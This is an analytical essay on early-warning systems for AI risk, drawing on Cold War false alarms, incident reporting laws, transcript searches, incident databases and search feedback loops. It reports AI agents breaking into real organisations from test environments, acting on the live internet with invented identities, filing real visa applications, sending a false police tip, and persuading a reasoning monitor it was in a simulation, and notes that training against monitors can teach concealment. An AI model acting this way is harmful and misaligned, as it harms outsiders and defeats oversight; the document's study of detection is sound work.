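Whether 3.5% is enough to act on depends on what it costs to be wrong. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the danger is real. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the money is wasted only if there is no danger. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. So it is better to warn when

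p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

If pausing one test needlessly would cost $100,000 and a break-in would cost $10 million, the threshold is about 1%, and a single alarm at 3.5% justifies the pause. If the proposal is instead to halt all the company's testing, at a cost of $2 million, the threshold rises to about 17%. Two independent alarms would justify the halt, but one alarm or the two correlated alarms would not.

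The formula assumes that a correct warning prevents the whole loss and causes no losses of its own. If the pause would prevent only half the damage, M should include only that half. A developer bears the losses from its own delays, but another company may bear much of the damage from the break-in, as Hugging Face did. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore set its threshold too high.

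The American missile-warning system had different thresholds for different actions. Officers at the command centres first held a "missile display conference", a quick call to look at the data. If the threat seemed possible, they moved to a "threat assessment conference" with more senior people, and finally to a "missile attack conference" with the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), lists 3,703 routine display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 and another 147 about possible threats to North America, but only four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences. If the president had been called for all 3,850 display conferences, he would soon have stopped paying attention.

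Before June 1980, nobody recorded how often the system's own computers or communications equipment produced a false message. Spokesmen guessed that it happened two or three times a year.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed Soviet missiles on their way (1,400 of them, according to a National Security Archive summary). The attack looked realistic because it was a simulation from test software that had somehow got into the live display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that the warning appeared at four command centres at once. The other three were displaying NORAD's output, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack, although it seemed to rule out a local fault.

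At least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches (quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). Accounts of the timing differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists says leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellites failed to confirm any missiles, but the Archive's summary says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

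The next June, a computer chip costing about 46 cents began putting 2s in place of 0s in the messages that NORAD sent constantly to check its lines. Early on 3 June, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty officer sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines. According to Hart and Goldwater, staff concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command centres were seeing different numbers.

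The alert still lasted about half an hour. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs it minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) and finds no good reason why officers escalated to a threat assessment conference when they already believed the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater say the officers did it to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false warning recurred and bomber crews started their engines again. The US Department of Defense told Carter in *False Missile Alert* (1980) that a software fix installed after the first alarm did not immediately recognise the second.

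Podvig thinks somebody should have hesitated before sounding that second alert. Hart and Goldwater considered such alerts prudent, since aircraft on the ground would have had only minutes to escape, and the threshold formula supports them if starting the engines does little harm. But it may have been dangerous, because Soviet officers might have seen the American alert and responded with their own. When reporters asked about this at the time, a defence official would not rule it out.

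The best-known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported several missile launches from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he was not certain. *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) says he was influenced by the lack of confirmation from ground radar, which he trusted more. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives his other reasons: a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense year, the Americans would hardly start a war with a handful of missiles, and the system was new and known to make mistakes. The operators' visual check had also found nothing. In Bayesian terms, the base rate of an attack was low and the satellite alarm had a poor likelihood ratio.

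Podvig argues that the danger was somewhat exaggerated. Several higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating. An investigation blamed software that had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

In all three years, people checked the alarm against a source that did not share its fault and found no support for it. Checking whether the reported attack made sense was less reliable. It worked in 1980, when the numbers were nonsense, and for Petrov, who saw only a few missiles. It would have failed in 1979, because the simulation was designed to look like a real attack. Podvig asks what the officers of 1980 would have done if a sophisticated AI system had written the assessment on their screens. They had direct sensor data showing no attack and still gave weight to random numbers.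 A fluent explanation would have been harder to dismiss, and calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the system had reached its assessment.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings, known as the "cry wolf" effect. Most of that evidence is about weather.

Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to salt roads against ice, some of them with advice from a computer. Participants trusted the computer less and followed its advice less often when 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. The effect was moderate, but the false alarm rates differed by only four percentage points. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons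 and Sutter, 2009) found more deaths and injuries in areas of the United States where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false.

By contrast, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents overestimated the accuracy of the warnings. Oddly, those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take protective action. These results can all be true. People may react to false alarms when they notice them, as participants in an experiment almost always do, while most residents of a county never learn its false-alarm rate.

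The readers of AI warnings will mostly be officials and company staff, who keep count of false alarms, so the experiment may be the better guide. But professionals in the missile cases responded in different ways. American bomber crews responded in full to a second false alarm three days after the first. Podvig reports that Soviet operators, who knew their system was unreliable, tended to treat odd signals as malfunctions. This helped in 1983, but in a real attack it could have delayed their response.

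People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI models capable of serious cyber harm were months from public release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are 'months' away*). Someone who has seen no disaster by December may feel misled, although the agencies predicted only that such models would be released. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) finds that openness by warning agencies can help preserve trust. For an AI warning service, that would mean saying in advance what would show a warning to be wrong and, if it was wrong, explaining why.

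### Indicators that stop working

An indicator that works well one year can be useless the next. Suppose that 90% of dangerously capable models pass a certain hacking test and 5% of other models do. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 18. Once almost every new model passes, the figures might be 99% and 90%, and the ratio falls to 1.1. Many benchmarks that once separated strong models from weak ones no longer do. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the best score had reached about 94% by 2026, so another high score there is weak evidence of a new capability.

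Developers can also make an indicator less reliable by training against it. If they penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions getting round a restriction, it may learn to get round restrictions without mentioning it. The monitor would then stop raising alerts, and the lack of alerts would no longer be good evidence that the model was following its restrictions.

This matters for companies' safety frameworks, because they mostly use capability levels as triggers. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in force at the start of 2026 requires safeguards before release once a model reaches a "High" level in biology, hacking or AI self-improvement, and during development once it reaches a "Critical" level. One sign of the Critical level in self-improvement is that AI has cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and has kept this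 up for several months. The framework calls this a lagging indicator. Anyone who waited for it would already be several months into the acceleration. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, set below the dangerous level, are better designed for warning, provided that models don't already score near the maximum on the tests behind them.

Anthropic ran into the problem with its own policy, which it revised in February 2026. It acknowledged that its models had come close to some of its preset capability levels, and that it could not tell from the available tests whether they had crossed them. If a model passes every quick test of biological knowledge, those tests can no longer show that it is safe, but they don't prove that it could help someone build a weapon either.

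Capability levels also leave out most of the list given earlier. They can establish that a model is able to break out of a test, but a developer needs the network logs to know whether agents are trying to. Analysts may also take time to accept replacements for worn-out indicators. The first two North Vietnamese regiments to enter South Vietnam arrived in the winter of 1964–65, and Grabo reports that the analysts responsible took ten months to accept that the regiments were there. Once they had accepted that North Vietnam was sending whole regiments, they rarely took more than two months to accept later arrivals. The evidence for the first two met the standards analysts later adopted, but they had not dealt with that kind of evidence before.

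## Gathering the information, and knowing what it leaves out

Only the company running the test could have seen the first five of the six indicators on the list for agents breaking out of a test. A warning service outside the company learns of an incident only if someone notices it, someone decides to disclose it, and the collector (the person or program that obtains information) finds the disclosure.

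Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year. Staff notice half of them, companies disclose a fifth of those, and a collector finds 60% of the disclosures, which leaves it with 6. If the companies check their logs properly the next year and notice all 100, the collector will have 12. A chart of its files will make the danger seem to double, although the models have not changed. This is collection bias, a systematic difference between what is happening and what the collected information shows. Each source on frontier AI has its own version.

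### What the law makes companies report

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the largest models to report some incidents. In October 2026, three US federal agencies added voluntary guidance.

| Rules | Who reports | What counts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Death or injury from a stolen model or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophe; a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
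| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of such models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
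| US federal guidance | Developers who choose to | Significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls; near misses | Voluntary |

The Hugging Face breach was an early test of these rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026, reports that California officials said the breach fell below the state's mandatory threshold. This is unsurprising, since nobody was hurt and SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A reporting law based on harm leaves out the earlier events that a warning service needs to hear about.

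OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. But the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learned with one another. GovAI points out that the public heard about this year's incidents from independent researchers, the companies themselves, their victims and government evaluators, even though several places already had reporting laws. It recommends extending those laws to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, which matters because deleted logs can't be searched.

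Including near misses would add much more noise. At OpenAI, agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in a few days, and it isn't obvious whether to count that as one near miss or thousands. The wording of the definition will probably matter about as much as having one.

The federal guidance has the broadest definition of an incident so far. An agent's action can count even if it affects nobody outside the company (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The guidance appeared shortly after Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website, after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. Nobody was hurt and nobody processed the applications, so California's definition would hardly cover the episode, but Hoefer thinks it closely resembles what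 the federal agencies describe. The White House has also announced that disclosure is "not optional" for AI companies, but it did not explain what would happen to a company that stayed silent (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

All these rules target a few large developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that this leaves out much of the danger. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer can't see what it does. Matias and Zhang therefore propose collecting reports from everyone in the supply chain and judging risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, rather than by the computing power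 used in training.

They also warn that New York's law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. Hoefer likewise writes that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. GovAI suggests piloting legal protection for companies that report early.

### What companies found in their own records

Reporting laws can't help with incidents that nobody has noticed. After OpenAI disclosed its breach on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began checking whether its own Claude models had ever reached the internet from a test that was meant to be sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that started on 23 July. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations,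 the earliest in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

For about three months, even someone who collected all public information would have found nothing, because neither the company nor, apparently, its victims knew. It is less clear whether anyone had seen a hint. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic again whether anyone there or at its testing partner had observed odd network traffic before 23 July, and who was supposed to be reading the logs. The company's first reply had not addressed the question.

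The search was also incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluation group METR, Anthropic came across a set of runs with internet access that the first search had left out. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

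"Nothing else as severe" did not rule out many less severe incidents. In October the company disclosed the visa applications, along with a false tip about a murder that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident in its own testing. In 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to help it get malicious code into an open-source project.

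The institute's figure is about 8% of runs. Anthropic's first search found 6 offending runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The two rates differ by a factor of almost 2,000 but don't conflict, because the institute counted runs of a single challenge in which agents acted on the live internet, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained access. Someone who wants a base rate for agents attacking outsiders could defend either one, but couldn't calculate a rate from a list of incidents that omits the number of runs.

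These searches also make a rise in reports hard to interpret. Break-ins by Anthropic's models begin abruptly in late July 2026 when plotted by the date of disclosure, but they begin in January when plotted by the date they happened, which is how Grabo wanted analysts to keep a chronology. Part of the summer's surge in reported incidents came from companies looking for the first time, but incidents may also have become more common, since newer agents can do more and work for longer. A company could separate these two effects by running one search over a couple of years of transcripts and dividing each month's incidents by the number of runs that month.

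The same problem distorts comparisons between companies. A developer that has searched hundreds of millions of transcripts will have a worse public record than an equally careless one that has searched none.

### News databases and public screenshots

Most public counts of AI incidents start from news reports. The AI Incident Database takes submissions, which editors sort and publish. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to find incidents in news coverage. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that relying on news favours events that are new, emotional or fatal. A coding agent that quietly works around a restriction seldom makes the news. The paper also argues that an entry can take days or even months to appear.

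A study by three researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, shows what can be found in sources other than news stories. They searched conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X, formerly Twitter, for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal its developers or users don't want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct order.

Their software gathered 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. Each had to mention AI, include a word suggesting scheming or shock, and contain either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap model discarded about 95% of them, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored those from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, and 895 reached the passing score of 5. After removing duplicates, the team had 698 incidents. The only one to score 8 involved an agent that offered code to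 a popular software project and, when the volunteer in charge rejected it, published a blog post attacking him.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, so more chatter about scheming can't account for all of the growth. However, people were also using agents more, and after a few famous cases users may have learned which screenshots were worth posting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept both possibilities, and without a count of the tasks agents performed, they can't establish whether a typical agent was misbehaving more often.

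The scoring also has a base-rate problem. The team checked it on 52 posts and found that the model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human experts agreed with each other. That is reassuring about ordinary judgments, but fewer than 1 in 200 of the screened posts passed. If the model wrongly passed just 2 posts in every 1,000, about 365 of the 895 that passed would be false, and a check on 52 posts would almost certainly not reveal it. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so a small change in how convincing people's screenshots looked could have moved many posts across the threshold. The 698 cases are useful as proof that certain behaviours happen outside laboratories, but they are a much weaker measure of how fast those behaviours are spreading.

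The study found no case of a model deliberately underperforming on a test, and no clear case of one hiding its true reasoning. This is almost no evidence about whether models do these things, because users can only post on X about deception they have noticed.

The OECD's monitor later picked up the study from the news. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry covering all of the study's nearly 700 cases, with an AI-written summary. Counting entries in that database therefore means counting news stories, not individual cases.

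Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, involves people more directly. Software sorts a very large number of news items, the forecasters discuss what remains, and they publish a weekly brief with probabilities for some of the developments. The group focuses mainly on events that could kill more than a million people. This focus keeps the brief short enough to read, but it would exclude most of the near misses described here until they looked like the start of something far bigger. Sentinel also depends on someone making the information public.

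### Outside evaluators, insiders and satellites

Independent evaluators can see information that never becomes public, but only if a company lets them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of rogue agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all agreed to take part. The report does not cover developers that did not take part, and there is no reason to assume they resemble these four.

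Information that a company withholds can change an outsider's conclusion. In its August 2026 risk report, which it published with some material removed, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those with aims their developers didn't intend) had been low as of July. METR staff read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. Some examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a public reader would suppose.

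Such a gap can arise even when a company doesn't mean to mislead anyone. A detailed account of how an agent evaded a monitor could help someone do it again, so a company has better reasons to withhold its failures than its successes. Suppose an internal report describes ten tests of a monitor, which caught the agent in six. If the company removes three of the four failures for security reasons, the public will see a catch rate of 86% (six of seven) instead of 60%.

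Readers can partly correct for this if the reviewer tells them in which direction the missing material would shift the conclusions, as METR did here. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed while the company checked the text. For a second review in November, METR had much wider access to private data and the right to tell readers whether any finding depended heavily on redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

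In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders can verify much yet, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. If Cotra is right, readers can conclude little from a statement that an independent group has reviewed a company's safety until they know what the group saw.

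Insiders can reveal what a company would prefer to keep private, and SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers. But few people know the relevant facts, they risk their careers by disclosing them, and they report only what seems wrong to them. If everyone on a team believes an alert is harmless, as the responders at OpenAI may have done on 27 June, no one on the team will report it. Tips from further away can help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from April 2026, which led Anthropic to discover that a few outside contractors had exploited a flaw to use models they weren't supposed to have. The route had been open for several weeks.

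Analysts can use satellite images without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI and others combine images of data centres, including their cooling equipment, with building permits and chip sales to estimate how much computing power a company or country has. Large buildings are hard to hide and slow to build, so these estimates give good advance warning of who will be able to train very large models. Satellite images reveal little about what the computers are doing, and they would not have helped with the Hugging Face breach. A data centre that is training a dangerous model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. Rented or smuggled chips may also never be counted towards the company or country using them.

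### What AI collectors add and what they skip

AI systems have made some of this collection possible for the first time. A person reading one transcript a minute, eight hours every working day, would need more than 75 years to read the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed. An agent can also read a Chinese forum and a Korean company filing in the same hour, and it doesn't get bored when little is happening. In the scheming study, nine models each scored the same posts three times, and each model's scores stayed largely the same.

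An AI model that scores posts consistently also repeats its mistakes. That consistency ends when the service switches to a newer model, so a trend that spans the switch may reflect the change of model rather than a change in the posts. The old model should score a sample of the new posts before anyone relies on the trend.

Omissions are harder to notice than mistakes, because a list of findings looks the same whether or not the collector could open the best source. Many news sites block automated visitors, and others require a subscription. An agent that opens the first thirty search results will miss a local newspaper's report at number ninety. Anything that doesn't match the query is lost before a model can judge it. The scheming study, for example, never collected careful written accounts that had no image or chat link. Anthropic's wide search began with signs of internet access, so it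 could easily have missed an agent that did damage entirely inside the company's network. The collector's first findings also tend to shape its next queries.

An AI collector that reads other agents' reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tested several newer monitors on its own incidents, its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But one type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had argued that it was only in a simulation and the monitor accepted this as true.

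A log can reveal some of these gaps if it records every query, every page that failed to load and the number of results left unopened. Checking a random sample of the discarded material also helps, but only to detect common omissions. If somebody reads n discarded items and finds no incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Anthropic's first pass set aside roughly 472 million transcripts. If somebody read a random million of them and found nothing, there could still be up to about 1,400 incidents in the set. For rare events, it is more informative to disguise the details of known incidents, mix them into the material and count how many the collector finds.

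### Estimating how much every source missed

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals there are when they can't catch them all. They mark the fish they catch on one day, release them, and see what share of the next day's catch is marked. Analysts can use the same arithmetic on two incident databases, estimating from the overlap how many incidents both missed.

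Suppose one database lists 60 incidents, another lists 40, and 12 appear in both. The second database has caught 12 of the first one's 60, or 20%. If it catches 20% of all incidents, and it holds 40, there must be 200 in total:

total = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

Together the databases contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so about 112 of the estimated 200 are in neither. Because only 12 incidents appear in both, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. A standard version for small samples gives a total of about 191, with a 95% range of roughly 117 to 265.

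The method assumes that an incident's presence in one database makes it no more likely to be in the other. Two databases that rely on the same newspapers violate this assumption. Suppose 500 incidents happened and newspapers covered 200 of them. If each database draws separately from that coverage, they will share about 12 incidents, and the formula will again give 200. That is a fair estimate of how many incidents the newspapers covered, but it misses the other 300, which could not enter either database and so could not affect the overlap.

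The error gets worse if both databases favour the most famous stories. If that raises the overlap from 12 to 24, the estimate falls to 100. The databases would then hold 76 different incidents, so the analyst would conclude that about 24 were missing, when the real number was 424. By contrast, if the databases describe shared incidents so differently that the analyst fails to recognise 4 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises to 300. Databases that specialise in different kinds of incident also inflate the estimate.

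Comparing sources works better when they miss things for different reasons, as with a developer's search of its own transcripts and the intrusions that victims detect themselves. The search depends on which transcripts the developer kept and how it searched them, while detection by victims depends on their security. Anthropic's July search provides a very small test. The company had reached two of the victims it found, and neither had detected the break-in. With no overlap between the two sources, the formula gives no total. Victims' reports evidently cover too few of these break-ins to show how many the company's own search missed.

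## Deciding where to look next without confirming what is already believed

An estimate that two databases have missed about 112 incidents does not show where to find them, so someone has to choose where to search next. The analyst is usually the best person to do this. The analyst has the whole file and can notice that five developers have disclosed break-ins by their agents while a sixth, with similar models, has disclosed nothing. The analyst also knows which missing fact would change the conclusion. Without that guidance, collectors tend to gather whatever is easiest to get.

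An analyst's requests for information reflect what the analyst already believes. Suppose an analyst suspects that Developer A is careless, and asks for ten searches on A and one on B. If the two are equally careless, the searches will turn up about ten times as many incidents at A, and the results will seem to justify the suspicion. This is a feedback loop, in which analysts' beliefs influence where they look, and what they find there strengthens those beliefs.

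Customers can drive the loop too. Practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief want customers to be able to query the analysts' latest judgments at any time, so that their questions sharpen the team's priorities. This would make the service more responsive, but a minister who keeps asking about Developer A would get better and better information about A, which would give the minister more reasons to keep asking about it.

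### Operation RYAN

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), which published his speeches, points out that he had no evidence NATO intended one. The search became known as Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

In February 1983 Moscow sent its station chiefs in the West seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. The chiefs were to find out where government leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. According to the Nuclear Museum, officers in London also had to watch for changes in the number of lit windows at night and in the price of blood, although nobody in Britain paid for blood. Other tasks made more sense, and the National Security Archive thinks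 that watching missile depots and communications lines might have revealed a real attack.

By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, 2014) describes a full catalogue from the East German archives, with items ranging from activity in the White House parking lot to the mass slaughter of cattle. Some items mirrored how the Soviet bloc would have prepared for war. East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which helped with the search, reported that it could cover 226 of the indicators to some degree. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, finds no sign that anyone ranked or weighted the indicators, or fully dealt with the risk of a false alarm. That risk was considerable, because if each indicator had only a 2% chance of appearing in a quiet month, about six would still appear on average.

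The KGB also had a computer model. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board declassified in 2015, describes the model's database of 40,000 weighted elements. The model scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and in serious danger below 40, and by 1984 the score was 45. The board could not establish how much this score influenced the Soviet leadership.

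The model measured relative strength, so it could not test whether the United States wanted to attack. KGB analysts had assumed that the Americans might strike if they had decisive superiority. A bad year for the Soviet economy would therefore have made an American attack look more likely.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later wrote that RYAN created a "vicious spiral" in which stations felt obliged to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board gives examples from March 1984. The head of the London station had an officer report a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base. The story came from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because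 blood drives were on the list, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. By then most of the London officers doubted the whole effort, and Moscow repeatedly had to remind them to send their fortnightly reports. They still forwarded whatever they could find, and they sent ambiguous items without clarification, so Moscow did not learn of their doubts from the reports.

The US government seems to have added to this evidence by accident. The FBI told the board that American agencies running double agents had sometimes supplied material that could be read as preparation for a first strike. An opponent who knows what a service expects can deliberately supply material that fits. CrimeReads compares Andropov with Hitler, who was certain that the Allies would land at Calais in 1944 and whose spies, with help from Allied double agents, told him that they would.

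### How much harm the loop did

The board concluded that a "self-reinforcing cycle" had formed, in which the leaders' fear led to more reports, which increased their fear. It was most worried about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The board thought the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, call the board's review the strongest evidence to date that the danger was real, because the board could see all the American intelligence files.

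In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles replies that American files can show only what Americans believed about Soviet fears. Using East European archives, he finds that RYAN was still a research project during the exercise. About a month earlier, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Most of the evidence connecting RYAN to the exercise comes from Gordievsky, who told the story several times. The memoirs of senior Soviet officials do not mention the exercise. Miles also quotes Andropov telling the East German security minister in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Andropov then added "Maybe I am wrong", according to the longer extract that the National Security Archive prints.

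Miles makes a good case that RYAN did not bring the world to the brink of war in November 1983, but his evidence against the existence of a loop between Moscow and its stations is weaker. The stations had their instructions by February 1983, whatever state the computer was in, and the board's examples from London date from four months after the exercise. Those examples do not independently support Gordievsky's account, since Jones and colleagues think he was probably the source of the review's new details about RYAN. The East German records are more useful. In August 1984 a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart that the indicators needed revising, and mentioned "the problem of not getting deceived". The loop was probably real, but its effect on Soviet leaders remains uncertain. Fischer judged the Soviet fear genuine in his 1997 history for the CIA and still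 does, but he now says that Gordievsky's cables and accounts had mesmerised most commentators, himself above all.

RYAN continued after Soviet fear of a nuclear attack had faded. The last KGB chairman, Vadim Bakatin, recalled regular reports that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. The West had no plan to attack in 1983 or in 1989, so the shift from alarming to reassuring reports probably had more to do with what Moscow expected to hear.

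American analysts also failed to test what they already believed. They took the Soviet alarm for propaganda and did not study it closely. The board found that signs of the scare began appearing in the early 1980s but that the first formal estimate came only in 1984. Double agents had revealed that Soviet-bloc services had changed what they were asking for. This was good evidence of what Moscow feared, but nobody connected it to the national list of warning indicators.

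### The mathematics of searching where something has already turned up

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models what happens when a city sends its police wherever they have recorded crime before. The model applies to any search guided by past records.

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, have one recorded incident each. Every day a warning service picks one of them at random to search, with each developer's chance of being picked proportional to its number of recorded incidents. Each search has the same chance of finding a new incident, say 10%, and each new incident is added to that developer's record. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after a game in which a player draws a coloured ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour.

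The first new record is equally likely to be A's or B's. If it is A's, then A has two of the three records, and the next new record is A's with probability 2/3. So after two new records:

- both are A's with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- both are B's with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- each developer has one with probability 1/3

After n new records, A is equally likely to have received any number of them from 0 to n. In the long run, A's share of the file settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time, one of two equally safe developers will end up with more than three-quarters of the records. More searching will not correct this, because the distorted file is now used to choose where to search.

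A larger starting file helps by narrowing the range of likely final shares. If A begins with a records and B with b, A's final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1). With ten records each, A's share ends up between about 29% and 71% in 95% of cases.

Now let the true rates differ slightly, so that a search finds an incident 10% of the time at A and 11% at B. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of records, and λ_A and λ_B the true rates, then

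probability that the next new record is A's = n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

B's fair share would be 11/21, or about 52%. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share instead tends to 100%.

That limit can be very far off. If A and B started with equal numbers of records and chance played no part, B would need about 31 billion times its original number to hold 90% of the file. If B's true rate were twice A's, an 81-fold increase would be enough. When the difference is small, early luck will matter far more than the true rates in any file that a warning service could compile. The drift is faster if old records disappear, because the proportions of a small file change more easily. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues used estimated drug use in two districts of Oakland, California, and gave each record a 1% chance of vanishing every day. The district with more drug use should have received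 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them.

Their correction is to discard records in proportion to how often the police visit. Suppose 900 of 1,000 searches go to A and 100 to B, and both developers have a true rate of 10%. The service finds 90 incidents at A and 10 at B. It then discards 90% of A's new records and 10% of B's, which leaves about nine of each. In general, if p is the share of searches that go to A, the chance that a given search adds a record is

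- for A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)
- for B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

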